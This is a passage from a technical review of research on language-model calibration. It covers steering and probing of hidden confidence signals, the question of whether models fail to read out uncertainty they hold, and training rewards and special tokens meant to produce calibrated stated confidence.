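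Models can also change their confidence when prompted to. *Language Models Can Coarsely Modulate Entropy Under Instruction* (ICML 2026) gave open models two options, neither of them correct, and told the models to be as certain or as uncertain as possible. Several models shifted their output entropy in the requested direction, and more explicit instructions worked better.

Comparing hidden states under the instructions revealed a direction that the models use for this task. Adding this direction to the hidden states also changed the entropy when the prompt contained no such instruction. At least some models can therefore turn an internal signal into less extreme probabilities. The study doesn't show whether they do this when they are likely to be wrong, because the task has no correct answer and the probabilities can't be compared with accuracy.

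### A fixed push and a strength for each question

Steering that lowers every confidence by the same amount can leave the expected calibration error (ECE) unchanged even when the model is overconfident. Suppose a model gives half of its answers with 90% confidence and gets 90% of them right. It gives the other half with 80% confidence but gets only 50% right. The ECE is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15. Lowering every confidence by 15 points makes the model underconfident by 15 points on the first half and leaves it overconfident by 15 points on the second, so the ECE is still 0.15. Any fixed reduction of up to 30 points gives the same result. Lowering confidence by 30 points on only the second half would bring the ECE to zero, but this requires knowing which answers are in that half.

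Stated confidence responds smoothly to steering. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence on mathematics problems was 45% without steering, 18% with strong negative steering and 86% with equally strong positive steering. This is clear evidence that steering can control stated confidence, but not that it improves calibration, because the same positive steering would raise confidence on problems that the model always gets wrong.

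Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, tested the distinction on a related decision, whether a model should act, for example by calling a tool. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well a model tells the cases apart from how ready it is to act. Let $H$ be the share of cases in which it acts when it should, $F$ the share in which it acts when it shouldn't, and $z$ the function that turns a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

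$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(z(H) + z(F)\bigr)$$

The sensitivity $d'$ is a form of discrimination, and the criterion $c$ is the threshold. When $H$ is 69% and $F$ is 31%, $d'$ is 1 and $c$ is 0. A model that acts more readily might have an $H$ of 84% and an $F$ of 50%. Its $c$ drops to −0.5, but its $d'$ is still 1, so it is no better at telling when to act.

Dong and colleagues steered five models towards acting and chose strengths that kept $d'$ within 25% of its original value. Steering raised the share of cases in which Mistral-Small-24B called a tool from 37% to 55%, but lowered its accuracy by 3.2 points. Across five benchmarks, steering towards acting lowered accuracy (averaged over the two kinds of case) in 12 of 25 combinations of model and benchmark. When they used 50 labelled examples to choose the sign and strength for each benchmark, accuracy fell in only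 one combination.

When the answer was a single token such as "Yes", a much simpler correction, adding a constant to that token's logit, did as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations. This suggests that the steering vector mostly moved a threshold, which software can do after the last layer without changing the hidden states.

### Side effects on calibration and accuracy

Nikas and colleagues directly tested calibration after steering seven models along their ambiguity directions, and found only sporadic improvements on MMLU and TruthfulQA. One of their examples shows that steering can create doubt without a reason. Asked when the current Dalai Lama was born, a model first wrote that the question was unambiguous. With the ambiguity vector added, it wrote that the question could be slightly ambiguous because different people have held the title.

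The ECE of stated confidence may also fall while the ECE of another confidence measure rises. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested models in conversations where a user tried to persuade them. Afterwards, the ECE of stated confidence had fallen from 0.50 to 0.38, but the ECE of the answer's likelihood had risen from 0.23 to 0.41. Persuasion is different from steering, but a steering study that reports only one kind of confidence could miss a similar rise in the other.

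Some vectors change accuracy as well as confidence. *The Confidence Manifold* trained a probe for correctness on 200 TruthfulQA questions and steered along its direction on 617 others. Accuracy differed by 9.1 points between the strongest negative and positive steering, and by less than one point for a random direction. The paper graded answers by counting words shared with correct and incorrect reference answers, so part of the effect could be a change in wording rather than in accuracy.

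*Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) pushed the hidden states of Llama-3.2-1B towards more confident regions. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.6 points across four sets of reasoning questions, with the largest gains where the model had been least confident. The paper warns that the method may reinforce errors the model already makes confidently, which are the most important errors to catch through calibration.

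*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) steered models that run the same layers repeatedly, using directions from probes and mean differences. Steering changed the outputs but did not improve the success rate as intended, although each test covered only a few tasks.

Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, report more consistent improvements, from a method that they call steering but that leaves the hidden states alone. A probe reads the hidden state for each answer option $j$ and predicts how far the option's probability $p_j$ is from the ideal value of 1 or 0. Software centres these predicted corrections $\hat r_j$ so that they add up to zero, and then adds them to the probabilities:

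$$p'_j \propto \max\bigl(p_j + \gamma\,(\hat r_j - \bar r),\, 0\bigr)$$

With $\gamma = 1$, corrections of −0.2 and +0.2 turn options at 50% and 40% into 30% and 60%, so the answer changes too. Across three models with about 7 billion parameters, accuracy improved by 10% and ECE by 50% on average. The probe needed at least 8,000 labelled questions, but it also helped on four benchmarks it wasn't trained on. It works because it computes a separate correction for every option of every question. Like the other corrections to output scores, it doesn't change what the model writes about its own confidence.

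Steering can change the confidence a model states, but in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, the stronger the steering, the more accuracy fell when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same response. The paper therefore uses a probe to set the steering strength for each question and steers only in a separate run, where the model rates its confidence without solving the problem.

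## Probing and causal tests of whether models read the uncertainty they hold

Using a probe to set the steering strength can work only if the hidden states already indicate which answers are likely to be wrong. The argument that models fail to read this information runs:

1. A model's hidden states predict whether its answers are right.
2. Its stated confidence does not follow that prediction.
3. The fault therefore lies in how the model reads its own hidden states, so giving it more information may not help.

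Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit". *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) draws the same conclusion from their work and from research on the components that inflate confidence.

Much evidence supports the first premise. For example, *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* uses a probe based on eleven geometric features of how the layers' updates add up through the network. Using the probe to choose which answers to withhold gave an error rate, averaged over all levels of coverage, up to 21 points lower than using the highest token probability.

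For the second premise, *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 30 open models with their token probabilities. The correlation averaged only 0.135 across individual questions, but it was 0.48 between averages for each combination of task, model and prompt. Stated confidence is therefore more informative about the model and task than about which answer to trust. These figures compare two kinds of output, but the argument needs a comparison with the hidden states.

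### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar made that comparison in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, with questions from MATH, MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They measured a model's accuracy on each question as the share of right answers in 50 attempts. In a separate prompt, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it was that it could solve the question, without solving it. They then trained linear probes to predict the accuracy and the stated confidence from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

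In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the probes explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy on held-out questions and 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The two probes' weight vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 in every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states, and that its generated text does not reflect that chance.

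A cosine near zero is weak evidence for this, because unrelated directions in a large space are almost always close to perpendicular. Hidden states in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 coordinates, and the cosine between two random directions in $d$ dimensions typically has a size of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{3584}} \approx 0.017$$

Perpendicular probes can make identical predictions. If coordinates $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal, a probe that uses only $h_1$ and one that uses only $h_2$ have a cosine of zero but always make the same prediction.

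Miao and Ungar address this in an appendix by comparing groups of ten directions. For both accuracy and stated confidence, they fitted a probe, removed its direction from the hidden states, and repeated this until they had ten directions. Removing the ten accuracy directions left the stated-confidence probe with 96% to 99% of its R², and removing the ten stated-confidence directions left the accuracy probe with 72% to 96%. When they removed a quantity's own ten directions, its R² dropped to about zero, so each group had captured nearly everything a linear probe could find, including duplicates like $h_2$.

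The removal test answers the objection about chance well, but it describes the fault more than it explains it. If ratings hardly vary with accuracy, for whatever reason, a probe for ratings will differ from a probe for accuracy. The same geometry would appear if the model based its ratings only on the style of the question.

A model may also have more than one accuracy signal that its ratings could follow. Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025), in *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, trained a separate correctness probe on each of 16 question sets. In Llama-3.1-8B, nearly all the probes' directions were close to perpendicular to one another. Most predicted correctness well on their own question set but performed near chance on many others, although directions from different sets of mathematics problems often worked on each other's questions. A model with many such signals has no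 single accuracy direction that its output could depend on, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that this inconsistency may contribute to wrong answers.

### What an accuracy probe detects

A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly just by recognizing easy questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting one model's correctness from another model's hidden states. It gave the same questions to Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained probes on the hidden state at each question's last token.

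On the full mathematics test sets, other models' hidden states predicted whether a model would answer correctly as well as its own did. On factual questions, this held for two of the three models. Two models were both right or both wrong on about 75% to 80% of questions, so a probe that detects when Gemma will succeed also mostly detects when Llama will. Ashuach and colleagues therefore looked at the questions that only one of two models answered correctly. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states then had a consistent advantage of about 5%, which grew in the later layers, but on mathematics they still had none.

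*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports similarly mixed results. When a probe compared answers to different questions, hidden states from early in the reasoning added little information beyond question difficulty. They could still help tell right from wrong answers to the same question.

These results bear on Miao and Ungar's calibration method, which they tested on MATH with a probe applied before the model writes an answer. The probe may mostly measure how hard a problem looks. That is useful for calibration, since a model should be less confident on harder problems, but it is weak evidence that the model has private knowledge of its own errors when another model can supply the same signal from the question alone.

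### Steering around the fault

The calibration method has two stages. A probe first predicts the model's accuracy $c_q$ on question $q$, with a correction fitted on validation questions. Miao and Ungar then use a curve $f(\alpha)$, which gives the average stated confidence at steering strength $\alpha$. They measured it at strengths from −2 to 2 and read it backwards to find the strength for each question:

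$$\alpha_q = f^{-1}(c_q)$$

If the probe predicts 40% and a strength of −0.5 brings the average rating to 40%, the question gets −0.5. The model then rates its confidence 50 times under steering, and the mean is the final score. These are the ECEs on MATH, with results for SteerConf, a method that combines ratings from cautiously and confidently worded prompts:

| Model | Stated confidence | SteerConf | Steered confidence |
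|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.463 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.243 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.195 | 0.107 |

The improvement is large. Steering tries to reproduce the probe's prediction, but neither the main results nor the appendix gives the ECE of that prediction. If it is as low as the ECE after steering, software could report the probe's prediction instead. A user who asks once would see a single rating, which may be further from the target than the mean of 50 ratings.

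Even a perfect result would show only that the hidden states carry usable information about accuracy and that steering can control the number the model states. It would not show that the model had learned to read its accuracy signal, because a probe outside the network reads the signal and steering makes the model state the result. The procedure does not change the model's own path from the signal to the stated number, and it could equally make the model state a random number or tomorrow's chance of rain.

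Miao and Ungar also steered instruction-tuned models with vectors from the corresponding base models. Varying the steering strength moved Llama's average stated confidence between 11% and 96%. They take this as a sign that instruction-tuned models still hold a confidence signal but fail to read it out. However, these vectors control stated confidence, so their effect on instruction-tuned models does not show that the accuracy signal also survived instruction tuning.

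### Confidence stored after the answer

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by Kumaran and his co-authors, instead traces how Gemma 3 27B produces confidence ratings on TriviaQA. The prompt contained a question, the model's short answer, a line break, and a request to rate the answer. The hidden state at the line break cannot depend on the later request. If it contains a confidence signal that affects the rating, the model must have computed that signal without being asked.

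Steering at the line break changed the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Steering at the last token of the prompt, just before the rating, worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect. This order of layers suggests that the model stores its confidence after the answer and retrieves it later.

The researchers tested this with activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of the network into another. They first replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages, which reduced high ratings to the lowest level. Restoring only the original hidden state at the line break partly restored the confidence. Inserting the line-break state from a question with a low rating into a run with a high rating lowered the rating, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings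 caused no such shift, so the stored state carries confidence and not just the content of the answer.

A final experiment blocked attention between chosen positions in a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. The digit changed in about 21% of cases when the rating position could not attend to the line break, compared with about 10% when it could not attend to either a control token or the whole question and answer. The rating therefore depends more on the state stored at the line break than on direct attention to the answer. But most digits stayed the same, so other routes must carry confidence too.

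Probes could also decode correctness and confidence at the token after the line break, but steering and patching there had no effect, so the information was present without affecting the rating.

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) tested whether the stored state also helps a model find its mistakes. Gemma answered 7,227 questions, rated its confidence, and then judged whether each answer was right. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. So it can tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent, but its threshold for rejecting an answer is too high.

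A probe on the stored state predicted these verdicts better than the model's outputs did, including its stated confidence. Among wrong answers, the probe's AUROC was 0.958, against 0.715 for the best combination of outputs. The paper calls stated confidence a "lossy readout of a richer internal signal". But the test measures how well the probe predicts the model's own verdict on an answer, so it does not show that the probe can detect wrong answers.

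In a further test, when Gemma replaced a wrong answer, the probe predicted whether the new answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.614, while the model's outputs did no better than chance (0.475). The stored state therefore contains some information about correctness that the outputs do not express, though not much.

### A signal that controls abstention

Models use their confidence when deciding whether to answer. Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B towards low or high confidence on multiple-choice questions that included an option to abstain. The model abstained on 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest steering towards low confidence, and 7% with the strongest steering towards high confidence.

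They estimate that 67% of the effect came from moving probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26% from changing how the model turned confidence into a decision. Moving probability away from the abstention option is almost the same as abstaining less, so this split is less informative than it looks. They also derived their vector from the margin between answering and abstaining, so it may partly encode a readiness to answer.

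Better evidence comes from confidence measured before the models had the option to abstain. In all four models tested, token probability and stated confidence each helped predict later abstention, even after controlling for the other. For GPT-4o, token probability had about ten times the effect of question difficulty or of how easily a search could find relevant text.

The same study also weakens the first premise. Just before the answer, Gemma's hidden state explained 58% of the variance in token probability and 39% of the variance in stated confidence. But it predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, about the same as token probability (0.62). When Kumaran and colleagues removed the part of this correctness signal that the two confidence measures captured, the rest predicted abstention no better than chance, so on these questions the hidden states held no useful information about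 errors beyond what the output expressed.

The model thus uses a confidence signal well enough to control abstention, but its stated confidence correlates only weakly with its token probability (0.3 to 0.4). Models may therefore use their uncertainty for one behaviour and use it poorly for another.

### Hedging, abstaining and giving a number

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) compares three ways of expressing the same uncertainty in Qwen3-4B, using short stories. In one story, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it is not in the white box. The question is whether it is in the blue box. The story leaves this open, so the model should write that the pencil "might" be there, reply "I don't know", or give a low score on a scale from 1 to 5, depending on the instructions.

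Qwen3-4B wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of the open cases when it could hedge in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. All the information was in the prompt, so missing knowledge cannot explain the difference.

Mazzaccara and colleagues then looked for internal features that were more active in the open cases and pushed the next word towards "might" or "could". Tripling the activity of the top 20 features corrected nearly all of 34 errors in hedging. It also changed 30 of 82 wrongly confident answers to "I don't know", but lowered only one of 241 wrong scores below 5. Suppressing the same features removed all correct hedging, while suppressing the top certainty features had no effect on correct assertions. They conclude that certainty is the model's default and that a small group of features has to override it.

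The researchers selected the features for their effect on words like "might", so the features should work best for hedging. But they also affect abstention, which shows that the signal is not tied to particular words. The numeric score barely changed because the model already gave "5" an average probability of 95% in these cases. Strengthening an uncertainty signal may therefore change how a model phrases its answer without changing its numeric rating.

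Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the model components that produce high confidence ratings. They tested Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which first answered a question and then rated their confidence in the answer from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they made a second prompt that was identical except that the right answer replaced the wrong one. They measured the model's preference for high ratings as the average logit of ratings from 70 to 99 minus the average logit of ratings from 0 to 30.

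Zhao and colleagues used cases where the model rated the wrong answer much higher than the right one to trace which components raised the rating. The most important ones were mainly in the middle and late layers, and at least eight of the top ten recurred across datasets. Removing 3,000 connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high numbers. These components responded to the answer in the prompt largely regardless of whether it was right.

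Steering the top ten components lowered Llama's ECE on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 0.570 to 0.020. Raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 cut the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but increased the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. The answers were already fixed, so accuracy could not have changed. The ratings moved closer to overall accuracy but became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Much of the fault that Zhao and colleagues corrected was a general bias towards high ratings, which can be removed without the model reading anything about the particular answer.

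### Reasoning as the missing computation

A rival explanation is that the model has not yet computed how uncertain it should be. Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this in *Read Your Own Mind* with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on 270 questions about facts and mathematics. They set a budget of reasoning tokens, and whenever the model stopped before using it up, the software added "Wait," and let it continue. The model then gave an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%.

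Without reasoning, stated confidence distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80, while accuracy rose from 41% to 63%. Some of the AUROC gain could therefore come from the change in answers. The factual questions give a cleaner comparison because accuracy hardly changed there (51% to 53%). On those questions, about 220 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.89 with a similar number of tokens.

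Podolak and Verma also gave the reasoning text to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, and had it predict the final answer and its probability. With about 3,400 tokens of reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty predicted wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's stated confidence (0.841 against 0.851). They conclude that DeepSeek has no accessible confidence signal at the start and has to explore possible answers first. This fits the finding that models given a soft token mostly follow its top candidate, since a network that pursues one candidate at a time may have to write out the alternatives before it can compare them.

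The evidence supports part of that conclusion. Podolak and Verma show that the model cannot state useful confidence without reasoning, but they did not train a probe on its hidden states, which may already have contained the signal. The two models' scores also correlated at only 0.57, so some of the information may not appear in the text. Like sampling, reasoning may turn information the model already holds into a form it can use. If so, "missing computation" and "reading failure" may describe the same problem at different stages.

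Reasoning did not remove the overconfidence either. After 100 to 500 tokens, confidence averaged about 95% for right answers and 80% for wrong ones. With 63% of answers right, the overall average was about 89%, or 26 points above accuracy.

Miao and Ungar seem to find the opposite: reasoning harms stated confidence. They compared the prompt that asks only for a rating with a joint prompt that asks for a rating and a solution. For each prompt, they computed a confidence direction and an accuracy direction, this time by subtracting average hidden states. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 with the rating-only prompt and −0.63 with the joint prompt, so high confidence went with low accuracy under the joint prompt. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect".

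But in the joint prompt, printed in their appendix, the rating comes before the solution. The model gives its rating before writing any reasoning, and the hidden states come from the end of the prompt. The change must therefore come from the instruction to solve the problem, and the results do not contradict those of Podolak and Verma, whose model reasoned before it rated. A joint prompt with the solution first would test whether reasoning itself does harm.

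### Directions for different causes of uncertainty

A model can be uncertain because a question is ambiguous, information is missing, or its sources disagree. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction for each of these causes, plus one for general uncertainty, in three reasoning models with 24 to 31 billion parameters.

Instead of training on right and wrong answers, they began with words that express doubt or certainty. For each word $a$, they calculated which direction in an earlier layer would raise that word's logit:

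$$g_a = (W\bar J)^\top e_a$$

$\bar J$ describes the average effect of a small change in that layer on later final-layer states, $W$ is the final readout, and $e_a$ selects the word. They averaged these directions over the doubt words in each category and subtracted the average for the matching certainty words. As a check, they compared hidden states from pairs of prompts that differed in one kind of uncertainty without naming it. The difference for conflicting evidence raised words such as "controversial", and the difference for missing information raised "cannot" and "unable".

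Each answer's score was the alignment of the hidden state at the end of the reasoning with the four directions, multiplied by the average token entropy. Only responses of similar length were compared, because wrong answers tend to be longer. The AUROC for detecting errors was 0.684 for Gemma 4 (0.661 with entropy alone), 0.710 for Qwen3.5 (0.689) and 0.683 for Magistral (0.626). Alignment alone scored 0.663 to 0.676.

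These gains are modest, but they are relevant here because of how the directions are built. Each direction comes from tracing words of doubt back through the network, so later layers can, on average, turn it into such words. Some information about correctness is therefore in a form that can affect the output, at least in these models and after long reasoning. Adding one of the directions also made the models hesitate on simple questions, so the later layers do respond to them. Braun and colleagues did not test whether the right kind of doubt then appears in the answer, or whether stated confidence becomes calibrated.

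### Telling a reading fault from a missing signal

Distinguishing between these explanations requires both a probe and an intervention. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) used probes to detect errors in earlier reasoning steps, but it claims only that the information can be decoded, not that the model uses it. An intervention has to change the accuracy signal without changing the rest of the hidden state. Miao and Ungar steered the direction for stated confidence, which shows that this direction affects the output but not whether the direction for accuracy does too.

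A suitable experiment would fix the answer first, as Zhao and colleagues did, because changing the accuracy signal earlier could change the answer itself. Researchers would train a probe on the hidden state just before the rating and check that it beats both question difficulty and a probe on another model. They would then move the hidden state along the probe's direction and watch the rating. The possible results point to different faults:

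| Probe predicts correctness | Changing the signal changes the rating | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| No | Not applicable | The signal is missing, or in a form the probe cannot read |
| Yes | No | The output does not read the signal |
| Yes | Yes, but ratings stay too high | The output reads the signal with the wrong threshold |

Running the same probe before and after reasoning would test Podolak and Verma's explanation. Suppose stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning and 0.80 with it. If a probe on the hidden state already reaches 0.80 before reasoning, the model had the information but did not use it when stating its confidence. If the probe reaches about 0.56 before reasoning and 0.80 after, reasoning made the information usable.

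Whether a model holds uncertainty that it fails to read may depend on the error. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) trained a confidence probe on models' reasoning and counted a wrong answer as undetected if the probe gave it at least a 50% chance of being right. Errors caused by a gap in the model's abilities went undetected more often than near misses. For near misses, a better readout could lower the model's confidence. When the hidden states don't indicate an error, the signal has to come from another source, such as a retrieved document, a tool or another model.

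## Training experiments that teach models to report or use uncertainty

If a model doesn't use information it already has, further training should be able to fix this. Training changes the weights that turn a question into an answer and a confidence, without adding facts about the test questions. Pan and colleagues' fine-tuning worked this way for credibility labels on documents. If the hidden states contain no sign of an error, such training should help little on new questions.

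The test is partly confounded because training also changes the hidden states, and the model learns from thousands of answers labeled right or wrong which kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

### Scores that reward an accurate confidence

Training needs a score for each stated confidence, and a badly chosen score teaches the wrong lesson. Let $q$ be the stated confidence, $p$ the true probability that the answer is right, and $a$ the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A scoring rule $S(q, a)$ sets a penalty for each combination, and under a proper one the true probability has the lowest expected penalty:

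$$p\,S(p,1) + (1-p)\,S(p,0) \;\le\; p\,S(q,1) + (1-p)\,S(q,0) \quad \text{for all } q$$

For the Brier score, $S(q,a) = (q-a)^2$, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term does not depend on $q$, and the first is zero only when $q = p$. A model with a 70% chance of being right therefore minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 70%. The penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for 90%, and 0.30 for 100%. The absolute error $|q - a|$ is not proper. Its expected value is 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%, so it would train the model to sound certain.

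Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning models gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as knowledge, and abstaining earns no more than a mistake. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty from that reward:

$$R = a - (q-a)^2$$

A model that states its true probability then earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average, which is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance of being right and 0.16 for one with a 40% chance. The reward therefore favours choosing the answer most likely to be right as well as stating confidence accurately. Log loss is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit, and using it here could reward deliberately wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with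 0% confidence would earn 0.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with eight paragraphs each. In a third of the questions both relevant paragraphs were present, in a third one was missing, and in a third both were. They then tested the model on new HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets:

| Training and confidence signal | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, other datasets | AUROC, other datasets |
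|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, stated confidence | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward, stated confidence | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, answer's token probability | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier reward, stated confidence | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

With the Brier term, accuracy on HotpotQA was only slightly lower (62.1% against 63.0%). On the other datasets, rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse than before training, while the combined reward roughly halved the ECE to 0.21, which is still poor. On HotpotQA, the answer's token probability was slightly better than the trained confidence at ranking right answers above wrong ones, so the training there mostly corrected the level of confidence.

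### Special tokens for confidence

A model can also learn to signal confidence through a token made for the purpose. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, added one token for "confident" and one for "unconfident". Their method, Self-REF, lets the model answer the training questions, appends the confident token to right answers and the unconfident token to wrong ones, and fine-tunes the model on the result. For wrong answers, training skips the answer and uses only the token after it, so that the model does not learn to repeat its mistakes. The confidence score is

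$$c = \frac{P(\text{confident})}{P(\text{confident}) + P(\text{unconfident})}$$

Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, give a score of 0.75.

The main test of Self-REF sent a small model's low-confidence questions to Llama3-70B. On MMLU, Llama3-8B with Self-REF matched the large model's accuracy after sending 39% of the questions. Fine-tuning also adds knowledge, so the fairest comparison is with a fine-tuned Llama3-8B that used its answer probabilities to decide which questions to send, and it had to send 90%. Self-REF needed to send the fewest questions on all four datasets.

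Its calibration was good but not always the best. Its ECE was 0.040 on MMLU, against 0.081 for the fine-tuned answer probabilities, and 0.066 against 0.059 on medical exam questions. Chuang and colleagues point out that better calibration does not guarantee better routing, which depends on how well the scores rank the answers. The routing results are also firmer evidence than the calibration table, which has inconsistent scores for one baseline. With ten bins, a Brier score can exceed the ECE by about 0.3 at most, but the table lists a Brier score of 0.736 and an ECE of 0.108 for that baseline.

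Zhang, Liu and Patras (2026), in *GrACE*, use a single special token, which the model learns to write after its answer. The confidence comes from the similarity between the last layer's hidden state $z$ at that point and the token's embedding $e$:

$$c = \frac{\exp(e \cdot z)}{\sum_k \exp(E_k \cdot z)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so $c$ is the probability of the special token. GrACE trains this probability to match a target between 0 and 1, whereas normal training would make it as high as possible.

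A linear probe scores each training answer from the model's hidden states. Answers with similar scores are grouped, and the share of correct answers in each group becomes the target for every answer in it. If 200 answers have scores between 0.6 and 0.7 and 110 of them are correct, all 200 get a target of 0.55. Training minimizes the squared distance to the targets, plus a second loss that keeps the model's original answers likely. The experiment comes close to a direct test of the reading account, because the targets reflect information that a probe can already extract from the hidden states.

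With Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, GrACE had an ECE of 0.059 and an AUROC of 0.810, and accuracy stayed the same. Stated confidence had an ECE of 0.115 and an AUROC of 0.700. ActCab, which reads the unchanged model's hidden states with a linear probe, had 0.078 and 0.727. GrACE therefore did more than copy a linear readout. It may have learned to combine the existing information nonlinearly, or it may have changed the hidden states.

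Zhang and colleagues also used the confidence scores to select answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each MathQA problem eight times, weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy from 79.6% to 81.8%. Stopping at the first answer above a confidence threshold gave 80.5% accuracy with an average of 4.5 answers per problem.

### Training on outcomes or on calibrated entropy

Targets like GrACE's take extra work to prepare. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, do without them and train directly on whether each answer was right. If $q_i$ is the model's probability of stating a confidence of $i$%, the loss is

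$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(a - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

This is the average Brier penalty over all the numbers the model might state. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.25 for stating 50%, for stating 90%, and for any mixture of the two. The expected penalty for stating 70% is 0.21, so the model does best by putting all its probability on that number.

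Training on HotpotQA reduced the ECE on new questions from that dataset from 0.480 to 0.041 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.677 to 0.103 for Ministral-8B, but only from 0.631 to 0.421 for Qwen2.5-7B. A proper scoring rule determines which report is best, but training may still fall well short of it. Averaged over HotpotQA and four datasets that were not in the training data, the ECE fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama. When the prompt asked for "high", "medium" or "low" confidence instead of a percentage, the trained models' confidence still ranked answers better than that of the baselines.

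Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, prepare a detailed target for every question. They sample several answers, turn each into a vector that represents its meaning, and build a matrix of the similarities between them. With $\lambda_i$ as the eigenvalues of the matrix, scaled to add up to one, the spread of the answers is

$$H = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$$

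The entropy is zero when the answers are identical and $\log N$ when all $N$ answers are completely dissimilar. Unlike semantic entropy, this measure doesn't require deciding which answers count as the same. Platt scaling then fits a curve $\sigma(AH + B)$ to labelled answers to convert the entropy $H$ into a probability $u^*$ that the answer is wrong.

In the final stage, the model sees a question with a fixed answer, reasons about its uncertainty and states a probability $u$ that the answer is wrong. Reinforcement learning rewards it for coming close to the target:

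$$R = 1 - \max(0.05,\; |u - u^*|)$$

If the target is 30%, stating 40% scores 0.90, and stating anything from 25% to 35% scores the maximum of 0.95. Absolute error is acceptable here because the target is a probability rather than a right-or-wrong outcome.

The results for Qwen2.5-7B, with TriviaQA and Natural Questions as the training data, were:

| Method | ECE, trained datasets | AUROC, trained datasets | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
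|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| No training, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy reward | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The two rewards taught the model to rank answers about equally well, but the entropy reward gave much better calibration. This is plausibly because a target of 30% carries more information than a single outcome of 0 or 1, so the model needs fewer examples to learn the right confidence level. The low ECE on GSM8K mainly indicates that the model's average confidence was about right on the new dataset, since the AUROC was only 0.667.

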